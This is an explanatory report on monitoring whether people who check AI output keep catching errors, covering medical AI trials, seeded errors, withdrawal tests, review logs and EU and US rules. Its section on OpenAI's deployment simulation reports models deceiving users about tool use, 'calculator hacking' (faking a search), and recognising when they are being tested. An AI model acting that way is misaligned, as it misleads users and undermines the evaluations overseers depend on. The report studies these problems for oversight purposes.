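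The study measured the effect of making AI available, whether or not endoscopists switched it on. Administrators need to know this effect when deciding whether to buy the devices, but it is less useful for learning how people change when they use them, because the researchers had no record of whether endoscopists used AI in each procedure. In a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80 percent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

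The researchers also had no data on polyp size, so they could not tell whether the devices helped find the more dangerous ones. Cancer detection did not differ significantly between the two groups. Calafiore reports that a large trial in Europe, which also randomises groups, should show whether the devices reduce cancer and deaths.

The study also did not test endoscopists' unaided skill. The Veterans Health Administration has since used the results to justify buying devices for all its facilities, which largely removes the opportunity for a long comparison. The agency could still learn something by switching the devices off on randomly chosen days, but this would show how endoscopists perform without AI when they use it on other days, not how they would have performed if they had never used it.

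### Introducing a system in steps

An organisation that intends to give everyone a new system can still randomise the order. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site starts with the old workflow, and randomly chosen sites switch to the new one at set times until all have switched. Sánchez mentions one such trial in acute stroke care. At the travel company, it might look like this:

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
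|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Old review | AI aid | AI aid | AI aid |
| Team B | Old review | Old review | AI aid | AI aid |
| Team C | Old review | Old review | Old review | AI aid |

Each team's results with the aid can be compared with its own earlier results and with those of teams still waiting. If every team's catch rate drops in month 5 because of a busy holiday season, the company can tell that the aid is not the cause, because the rate also dropped in team C, which is still waiting. The company can also stop after team A if something goes wrong. The Pittsburgh hospital had no such opportunity because it completed its introduction in six days.

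The design is weak at detecting slow changes. By the end, team A has used the aid for six months, but no team works without it after month 6. If skills start to decline after half a year, the company will have no unaided team to compare with. To detect such a decline, it would have to keep one team on the old review for longer, which managers may resist if the aid seems to be working.

More sites are using the system in later months than in earlier ones, so the analysis must also separate the system's effect from any general trend. This is difficult with three teams but easier for a developer with hundreds of customers. Companies often release software gradually anyway, and choosing the order at random would turn part of that release into an experiment, provided the customers agreed to measure their own reviews.

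### How many errors and how much time

Trials of human checks have to be large because reviewers can catch or miss only the errors that occur. Suppose the travel company wants to know whether a new arrangement has lowered the catch rate from *c*₁ to *c*₂. For a conventional test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, the number of errors needed in each group is about

7.84 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)².

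Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent in the share of errors engineers catch requires 290 errors in each group. If the agent makes errors in 2 percent of changes, each group needs 14,500 changes, and someone must find all the errors in them, including those the engineers missed.

Randomising teams further raises the number of errors needed, because engineers on the same team tend to catch and miss similar things. With *b* errors per team, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike results within a team are. If each team reviews 29 errors and *ρ* is 0.05, the multiplier is 2.4, so each group needs 24 teams instead of 10. Few companies could run such a trial alone using naturally occurring errors, which is one reason to use seeded errors.

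How long a trial should run depends on which change the evaluator is looking for. Delays like those in Pittsburgh can do harm on the first day. Complacency can set in within minutes, as it did in the flight simulator, but reviewers may also still be giving a new system their full attention during a one-week trial. Even a first-month result can mislead, since projects that adopted Cursor produced a burst of code that didn't last.

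Skills change over months or years. MASAI followed women for two years to count interval cancers, but screening took only 20 months, so the trial could not measure how radiologists perform after two years of reading with AI. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Berg notes that the trial covered a single round of screening and that the benefits may not last. ecancer reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for continuous monitoring after AI is introduced.

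### OpenAI's simulated releases

General-purpose AI systems are harder to test than a single-purpose mammography system because people use them for thousands of tasks, and a new version may arrive before a two-year trial has finished. OpenAI has tried to forecast how a new model will behave from conversations with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

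The team samples real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies that contain misbehaviour is the team's forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same grader on its real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

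The best-known result covers 27 comparisons, one for each of nine kinds of prohibited content in each of three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13. The exception was sexual content from GPT-5.2, where the simulation predicted a decrease but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

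This is a real improvement, but "12 out of 13" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nine of the 13 comparisons were retrospective. The team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for the four GPT-5.4 comparisons, and all four were correct. It is also easier to predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common than to predict how often it will occur. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

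The simulation has another advantage over conventional tests. Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 99 percent or more of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of the simulated conversations and about 5 percent of the real ones.

But deployment simulation does not model changes in users' work. The user in a simulated conversation wrote to the old model and never sees the new model's reply, so nobody can question it, check it, or paste it into a report. The method estimates the system's error rate *e* in the escaped-error formula for requests that people made to an older model, but not the catch rate or how many more items people will produce.

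Users' requests can change too. Williams and colleagues checked how much this mattered by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had started with each of the two models. The change in conversations caused much less error than differences between the simulated and real software. Without those software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is reassuring for small upgrades to a chatbot. But the main forecasts left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and the coding agent Codex, where people may hand over much longer tasks once they trust a new model. The team warns against assuming that the method would still work if models suddenly became much more capable.

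Rates of misbehaviour can also change after release. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused the variation. A forecast that is accurate in the first week may still be wrong by the third month.

Simulating agents is harder because they act on files and websites that have since changed. The team used another model to imitate the results of those actions for about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

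This could help with testing reviewers, although Williams and colleagues did not try it. The travel company could run a new agent on last month's requests, check the results thoroughly for faults, and give the same changes to engineers to review under ordinary time pressure. This would give it an early estimate of how often the agent makes errors and how often the engineers catch them. The company should use its own recent requests if it can. When the OpenAI team replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

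### Proposals for bringing users into the test

Ibrahim and colleagues argue for *interactive evaluations*, which include the people that deployment simulation leaves out. Researchers study people using a model over several exchanges and measure the effects on them as well as the quality of the model's answers. To test a coding agent this way, researchers might have engineers work with it for a few weeks and record how their reviews change.

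*Context specification* deals with an earlier step, deciding what to measure. People who know a particular workplace define the behaviour and outcomes that matter there, precisely enough for an evaluator to observe them. The travel company's accounts department might ask for the number of incorrect refunds that reach customers, which no benchmark would include. CIRCLE is a broader framework that combines methods such as field tests and studies over time to turn such concerns into measurements.

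These are proposals for designing evaluations, without results like those from MASAI or OpenAI to show how well they work. An interactive test can repeat the old mistake if it is short or if participants know that the researchers are watching for errors. Context specification could have helped in Pittsburgh if someone had listed the time between a child's arrival and the first dose of medicine. But the people consulted would have had to foresee that the new system might change that time, so it is safer to introduce the system in a few places first and look for effects that nobody listed.

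## Measuring reviewers' performance once the system is in use

A trial shows how reviewers perform while it lasts, but a company may use the system for years afterwards. Methods for monitoring people over that time are immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops held for the US standards agency NIST and a review of 87 papers, concludes that best practices and validated methods are only beginning to emerge. It lists human factors among six things to monitor, but summarises them as whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality, which leaves out how many errors those people catch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that audits of how people use AI have no good benchmarks and no clear starting point.

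Airports and airlines have much longer experience of measuring how well people work alongside machines, and a company can adapt some of their methods.

### Seeded errors at airports

Airports see too few real bombs to measure how well their staff find them. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, since a bag with a projected gun could also contain a real one.

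Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Seeded errors are therefore good for comparing periods, but they can overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

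One reason is that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been only slightly higher, at 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. The software also often put threats in bags with little else in them, which had a much larger effect. When the team left those images out, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

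The travel company therefore needs seeded faults that look natural and are also as hard to find as the agent's own. The best candidates are faults the agent has already made, especially ones a reviewer missed, such as the voucher error.

Reviewers may also come to recognise the tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate for projected threats rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, but the data could not separate these two effects. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, and the team recommends replacing the easiest ones faster once the average detection rate approaches 90 percent. Engineers talk to each other about interesting bugs, so a company would probably have to retire its seeded faults sooner than an airport retires its images.

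### Removing seeded errors safely

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like an explosive device. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software should have displayed "This is a test" after a short delay, but it didn't. Staff searched the bags on the conveyor belt and found nothing, because it was a test. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

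That failure was expensive but safe, because a projected bomb can't explode. A seeded fault in billing code is real, and if an engineer approves it and nobody removes it, the code will overcharge customers. The company should therefore make it technically impossible to release a seeded change, whatever the reviewer decides. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's scientific reasoning, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single known error. After a test on code, an engineer should review the verified copy afresh, as screeners do with the bag, and the company can then release it.

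Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats in tests may assume a bag is harmless once the software indicates that it isn't a test. The same could happen to an engineer who has found only seeded faults for months. Airports reduce this risk with covert tests, which also cover parts of the job that an added image can't, such as searching bags by hand.

The equivalent for AI is to seed errors early in the workflow, before any automated filter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Adding a bad transcript before the monitors run, rather than to the 50, would test whether it reaches a person as well as whether that person notices the problem.

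### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the travel company wants to know whether its engineers' catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall, and a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when nothing has changed. The number of seeded faults it needs in each period is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂))]² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²,

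where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. This gives (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.04, or about 82 after rounding up. (The simpler formula given earlier for trials gives 79.)

A reliable agent takes a long time to make 82 real faults. If a team reviews 100 changes a week and 2 percent are faulty, it takes 41 weeks. If a better agent makes faults in only 0.5 percent of changes, it takes more than three years. Seeding four faults a week provides 84 in 21 weeks, however good the agent is. At half an hour per review, engineers spend two hours a week reviewing the seeded faults, and someone also has to spend time preparing them.

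Seeding also changes how people review. In the earlier signal-detection example, the reviewer catches 44 percent of the faults when 0.5 percent of changes are faulty. Adding four seeded faults to every 100 real changes raises the faulty share to about 4.3 percent. If the reviewer minds missing a seeded fault as much as a real one, the best threshold falls and the catch rate rises to 83 percent. False alarms also rise, from about 2 to about 15 in every 100 sound changes.

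This effect is useful to airports because it counteracts people's tendency to miss rare targets. But the 83 percent figure holds only while the seeding continues. If a company seeds faults for a few months, puts the result in its risk assessment and then stops seeding, its catch rate will probably be lower than the one it reported.

The numbers are also too small to judge individual engineers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a *reliability* of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. A measure with reliability *r* has a reliability of

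*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

when it uses *k* times as many tests. If ten engineers share 84 faults, each gets about eight, so *k* is 0.084. If the airport's figures applied to them, the reliability of their individual scores would be about 0.16. The company can use the total to judge the check, but sending the two lowest scorers for retraining would be close to drawing lots.

### Working without the system

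Seeded faults normally measure how well people check with all their tools available. A *withdrawal test*, a scheduled period of work without the AI, measures unaided performance and gives people practice.

Airlines have a similar need, because pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. It says pilots should first consider the weather, traffic, the crew's experience and other factors that affect workload. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that many required hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not show pilots' true skill, and recommends also testing pilots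 with unexpected situations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation to test which skills the pilots had retained. The pilots' instrument scanning and control handling were mostly intact, although only 2 of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows how to steer.

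Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing. The experimenters also disabled the warning system and made the pilot's altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which fits the FAA's warning about exercises.

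The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. It did show that they were good at noticing a problem and handling the aircraft, but weaker at working out what was happening. An engineer who spends a day writing refund code by hand might likewise produce working code but forget that vouchers need separate treatment. This suggests that a withdrawal test should measure more than whether the code runs. To test human reviewers, the company could withhold the agent's summary and any AI reviewer's comments, then count how many seeded faults they find.

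Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that actively following what the automation does may preserve these skills, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence. If they are right, a company could get some of the benefit of withdrawal by having engineers predict what a change should do before they read it.

A day a month without the AI takes up about 5 percent of working time, and nobody has established how often people need such days. The results can overstate or understate how well people work without the AI. If managers follow the airlines' example and choose quiet days, people will probably do better than they would during a sudden outage on a busy day. People may also do badly for the first hour simply because they have forgotten where the old tools are. A withdrawal test also needs a baseline from before people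 had the system, as in the colonoscopy studies. Where working without AI would put someone at risk, the company can use stored cases, as airlines use simulators.

### What review logs can and cannot show

Software usually records how long each review took and what the reviewer decided, so collecting this data takes almost no effort. The *override rate* is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the *approval rate* is the share they accept. If reviewers have no other options, the two rates add up to 100 percent, so either can be calculated from the other.

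A falling override rate can mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have become less careful. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of sound outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The log gives only the total. The invented figures below show two very different ways for it to fall from 5.9 to 3.6 percent.

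| In 1,000 changes | At first | Later, with a better agent | Later, with less careful engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Faults caught | 40 | 16 | 17 |
| Sound changes rejected | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Faulty changes approved | 10 | 4 | 33 |

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends measuring the quality of overrides and how often reviewers escalate cases and report near misses. Checking whether overrides were justified helps find false alarms, but it would not distinguish a better agent from less careful engineers. About 44 percent of overrides are justified with the better agent, and about 47 percent with the less careful engineers. The two cases differ in the changes the engineers approved.

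To tell whether the agent has improved or the first engineers have become careless, the company can have a second engineer review a random sample of approved changes without knowing what the first one said. Suppose it samples ten changes a week for 21 weeks, 210 in all, and the second engineers find 90 percent of the remaining faults. On average they would find fewer than one fault if the agent had improved, and six or seven if the first engineers had become careless. If the company took three or more faults as a sign of carelessness, it would be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever was true.

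This record takes the most time to keep, at five hours a week for half-hour reviews. It also fails if both engineers miss the same faults, so the sample should go to people with different knowledge and more time. Faults found later provide another check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether each defect was found during review, after review or only once the work was in use.

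Review time is even harder to interpret than the override rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager who saw only the shorter times might have suspected skimming, while one who asked the users might have thought that accuracy had improved. Longer reviews don't guarantee accuracy either. In the coding-agent experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects, and some misread evidence of a defect.

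Very short review times are more informative than long ones. An engineer who approves a 600-line change in 40 seconds has not read it, but spending 40 minutes on it doesn't prove that the engineer understood it. Logs can also show whether reviewers' objections stop a release. If engineers object to ten changes and managers release eight of them anyway, the check is weak no matter how many faults the engineers find.

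### Workflow records

Logs show what happened at each review but not whether the company has since changed who does the reviewing. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose that organisations keep a *workflow record* for this purpose. It describes the process before AI and what the AI was supposed to achieve, then sets out:

- which tasks the agent has and what it may do on its own authority
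- where people review its work, override it or refer a case upwards
- what happens in unusual cases, and how people recover from a failure
- significant errors and actions by the agent that nobody intended
- the total effort, including checking and repair
- effects on people's skills, learning, careers and job satisfaction.

Counting the total effort can change whether a system is judged worthwhile. Wu and colleagues note that 70.7 percent of the Singaporean firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, but the official statistics do not fully account for checking and rework. If an agent saves an engineer ten hours of writing but creates six hours of review and five of repairs, the team loses an hour.

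Wu and colleagues would assess control and recovery when the system is designed, when it goes into use and at regular intervals after that, but they want learning and careers observed repeatedly over a long period. They argue that reviewers stay competent only if organisations give them enough real review work and enough experience of AI failures. The proposal to keep these records came out of a workshop, and they present no test of whether doing so improves oversight.

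People can easily start a record and then neglect it. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that assumptions about software become outdated as operating procedures change, and recommend stating the important ones explicitly, monitoring them and keeping successive versions. With such a record, the manager at the travel company who stopped asking for a second approval would have had to edit a dated entry, and whoever was responsible for the risk assessment could have seen the edit. But the record may still describe work as imagined rather than as done. Wu and colleagues would supplement it with evidence from employees, who may be using AI tools that nobody has approved. Following a few real changes from request to release and comparing what happens with the record would also help.

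### A monitoring plan for one team

Suppose ten engineers review 100 changes a week, spending half an hour on each change, and their company is about to have an agent write those changes. The company's risk assessment assumes that the agent introduces faults in 2 percent of changes and that the engineers catch 80 percent of those faults.

The company starts measuring 21 weeks before it introduces the agent. The engineers review their colleagues' code as usual, with four seeded faults a week, some of them taken from trial runs of the agent. Each engineer also spends a day reviewing 16 stored changes, four of them faulty, without AI assistance. The five-month wait is unwelcome, but the company can't measure the baseline once the agent is in use. If the engineers already catch far fewer than 80 percent of the faults, the company needs to revise its assessment before introducing the agent.

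| Measure | Baseline | How often | What triggers a new safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught in ordinary work | 67 of 84 | 4 a week, totalled every 21 weeks | 60 or fewer of 84, or 8 or fewer of the first 16 |
| Faults found by second review of approved changes | Same sample of colleagues' code | 10 a week, totalled every 21 weeks | 3 or more in 210 |
| Faults caught without AI | 32 of 40 | One day per engineer every 21 weeks | 27 or fewer of 40 |
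| Review time and volume | 30 minutes, 100 changes a week | Weekly | Median under 15 minutes, or over 150 changes a week, for four weeks |
| Override rate | Set in the agent's first eight weeks | Monthly | None by itself; a fall of a third prompts 210 extra second reviews |
| Workflow record | Version approved at introduction | At every change, with a check every 21 weeks | Any change to the model, the agent's authority or who must approve |

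The trigger for seeded faults is deliberately easier to reach than statistical significance. With a baseline of 67 out of 84, a fall would be statistically significant only if the engineers caught 55 or fewer. A trigger of 60 has about a 4 percent chance of going off in any period if the catch rate is still 80 percent, a 65 percent chance if the rate has fallen to 70 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it has fallen to 60 percent. An occasional false alarm is acceptable because it leads only to a new assessment, and the three tests that count faults would together produce about one every three years. The early rule for the first 16 faults is meant to catch a sudden collapse without waiting five months.

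The stored changes contain far more faults than ordinary work does, so the company should compare the unaided score only with earlier unaided scores. It also has to keep the difficulty of the seeded faults steady, for example by holding some back at the start for later periods. The limits on time and volume are matters of judgement.

The plan adds about 11 hours a week to the 50 the team already spends on review, not counting the time to prepare faults. That is a lot for code that sorts customer requests by date, and the company could drop the second reviews there. For billing code, the extra hours may cost little compared with a month of wrong refunds.

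If a trigger goes off, the company first checks for an innocent explanation, such as a batch of unusually hard seeded faults. If it finds none, it recalculates the risk with the measured catch rate. In 21 weeks the agent makes about 42 faults in 2,100 changes. About 8 of them escape at a catch rate of 80 percent, and about 17 at 60 percent. Whoever approved the system expecting about 8 escaped faults has to decide whether about 17 is acceptable. Until then, the company can reduce the number of changes or bring back the second approval.

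## What laws and company safety policies require when work changes

The monitoring plan for the ten engineers calls for a new safety assessment if the catch rate falls or someone changes who must approve. The company chose those triggers itself. Laws and developers' safety policies also require reassessment, but most require it when the AI system changes, not when the people around it change.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human checks

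Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for listed purposes in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent that edits refund code would not normally be. Suppose a retailer buys a ranking system that wrongly rejects 40 suitable people in every 1,000 applicants. At first, three recruiters read the rejected applications and reinstate 30 of the 40. A year later, only one recruiter reads them and reinstates 10. The number of suitable people who stay rejected has risen from 10 to 30, although the software is the same.

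In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes, like the retailer's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

| Provision | Who must act | Applies to the retailer's kind of system from | If the reviewers change |
|---|---|---|---|
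| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 | No new assessment |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | 2 December 2027 | No new assessment |
| Article 26, competent overseers | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | New reviewers must be competent |
| Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies | 2 December 2027 | Deployer updates its assessment |
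| Article 43, conformity assessment | Provider, or whoever substantially modifies the system | In practice, 2 December 2027 | Unclear |
| Article 72, monitoring in use | Provider | In practice, 2 December 2027 | No automatic reassessment |

(Articles 43 and 72 formally took effect in August 2026, but they have little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk do.)

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must identify the oversight measures before release and either build them into the system or leave them to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, but a similar prompt made no measurable difference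 in the flight experiment by Skitka's team.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This requirement does not cover hiring, so the retailer's cut from three recruiters to one does not break it.

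*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The retailer's provider can write a warning, but it cannot control how many applications a recruiter has to read in a morning.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers several things the travel company's risk assessment assumed about its engineer. Having enough time could count as support, though the article does not mention time. The article also does not require deployers to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's measures.

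The duty to use competent overseers presumably continues as long as the system is in use. If the retailer's recruiters lose the ability to judge an application, the retailer may be in breach, but Article 26 does not require it to check whether they have. The retailer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. As the earlier example of override rates showed, the retailer cannot tell from such logs alone whether the system has improved or the reviewers have become less careful.

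Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, so that they can tell whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include effective human oversight, so a thorough provider would want data on reviewers too. The 2026 amendments replaced the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan with a duty to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That template could include the catch rate.

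The amendments also weakened the *AI literacy* duty, the only provision in the table that already applies to a travel company in the EU. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Whether a staffing cut is a "substantial modification"

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper produced with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended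 purpose.

The retailer's cut may well affect compliance, since one recruiter may be unable to oversee the system effectively. But the retailer probably has not changed "an AI system", because the Act defines one as machine-based. The 2026 amendments did not settle this question.

CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance. Its own list includes retraining, new safety thresholds and changes to human oversight arrangements. If the Commission adopted this proposal, someone would at least have to consider whether the retailer's cut required a new assessment.

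A good argument against reading the definition so broadly is that a retailer that reorganised its recruiters could become legally responsible for software it did not write. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, including the conformity assessment. The definition also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so hiring a fourth recruiter might count as well, and a company might leave a failing review process alone to avoid the risk. The burden would be lighter if the EU's general guidance on product rules applied, because it allows companies to skip repeating tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

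Another argument that the retailer needs a new assessment rests on the provider's instructions. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every rejected application and the retailer drops that step, it is using the system under conditions that nobody assessed. That would breach Article 26, but it is less clear that it would also modify the intended purpose. And if the instructions require only "appropriate human review", one recruiter may satisfy them.

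Neither argument works for gradual changes. When recruiters become complacent or forget how to judge an application, nobody has made a modification on a particular date. The Act does allow for gradual change in software that continues to learn in use. The provider can specify the expected changes in advance, and the system needs no new assessment as long as it changes only in those ways. A regulator could treat reviewers similarly by asking providers to specify a minimum catch rate, below which the original assessment would no longer hold.

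CERRE describes a related problem in a hospital that connects four AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system then receives estimates unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse. Nobody has modified the alarm system, and the update to the first system may not count as substantial either. The law is therefore unclear even when the change is in another program, which is much easier to document than a change in a person's attention.

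Article 27 comes closest to a direct requirement to reassess when the human check changes. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems with listed purposes. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and a deployer that considers this description out of date must update it. A city council that cut its reviewers from three to one would therefore have to revise its assessment, but the retailer would not, because it is not one of the organizations covered.

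Even this duty is limited, because the council itself decides whether the description is out of date. It could also change "three reviewers" to "one reviewer" in the description without finding out how many errors the remaining reviewer misses.

Systems already on the market will be exempt from these rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk rules start, the rules will apply to that type of system only after a significant change in its design. Private deployers could therefore completely reorganise the human checks around an older system without bringing it under the rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

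### Medical devices and monitoring in the United States

The binding American rules on medical AI are also triggered mainly by changes to the product. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require the manufacturer of a cleared device to get a new clearance before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA can also approve a plan for certain changes in advance, much as the EU makes allowance for changes foreseen in the first assessment.

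If a hospital switches from two radiologists reading each scan to one, the manufacturer doesn't need a new clearance because the device hasn't changed, and it may not even know about the switch. The FDA generally lets hospitals, doctors and the states decide how medical work is organised, although the device's benefit may depend on those decisions. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, researchers tested the software together with a new rule about how many radiologists read each examination. Another hospital could buy the same software and adopt a different rule.

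In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, what should trigger further evaluation, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. These are the right questions for detecting complacency or lost skill, but a request for comments does not require manufacturers or hospitals to do anything.

The monitoring report that Rao and colleagues wrote for NIST is not binding either. Its open questions include what should trigger a re-evaluation, how often to monitor and who should do the monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted companies to measure baseline performance and set thresholds for how far a system could depart from it before someone reviewed the system. The plan for the ten engineers does this with the catch rate.

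Human factors came up relatively more often among workshop participants than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. A White House budget office memorandum requires US federal agencies to continuously monitor their own use of AI, but the requirement does not extend to a private hospital or travel company.

### When AI companies redo their own assessments

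Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also commit to assessing risk in their safety policies. They revise these policies often, so the requirements depend on the policy's date.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean that its earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and adding significant new features. Removing a human check could fit the general wording if the safeguards report relied on that check. But someone at OpenAI would have to recognize that the wording applies, because all the examples concern what users can do with the model.

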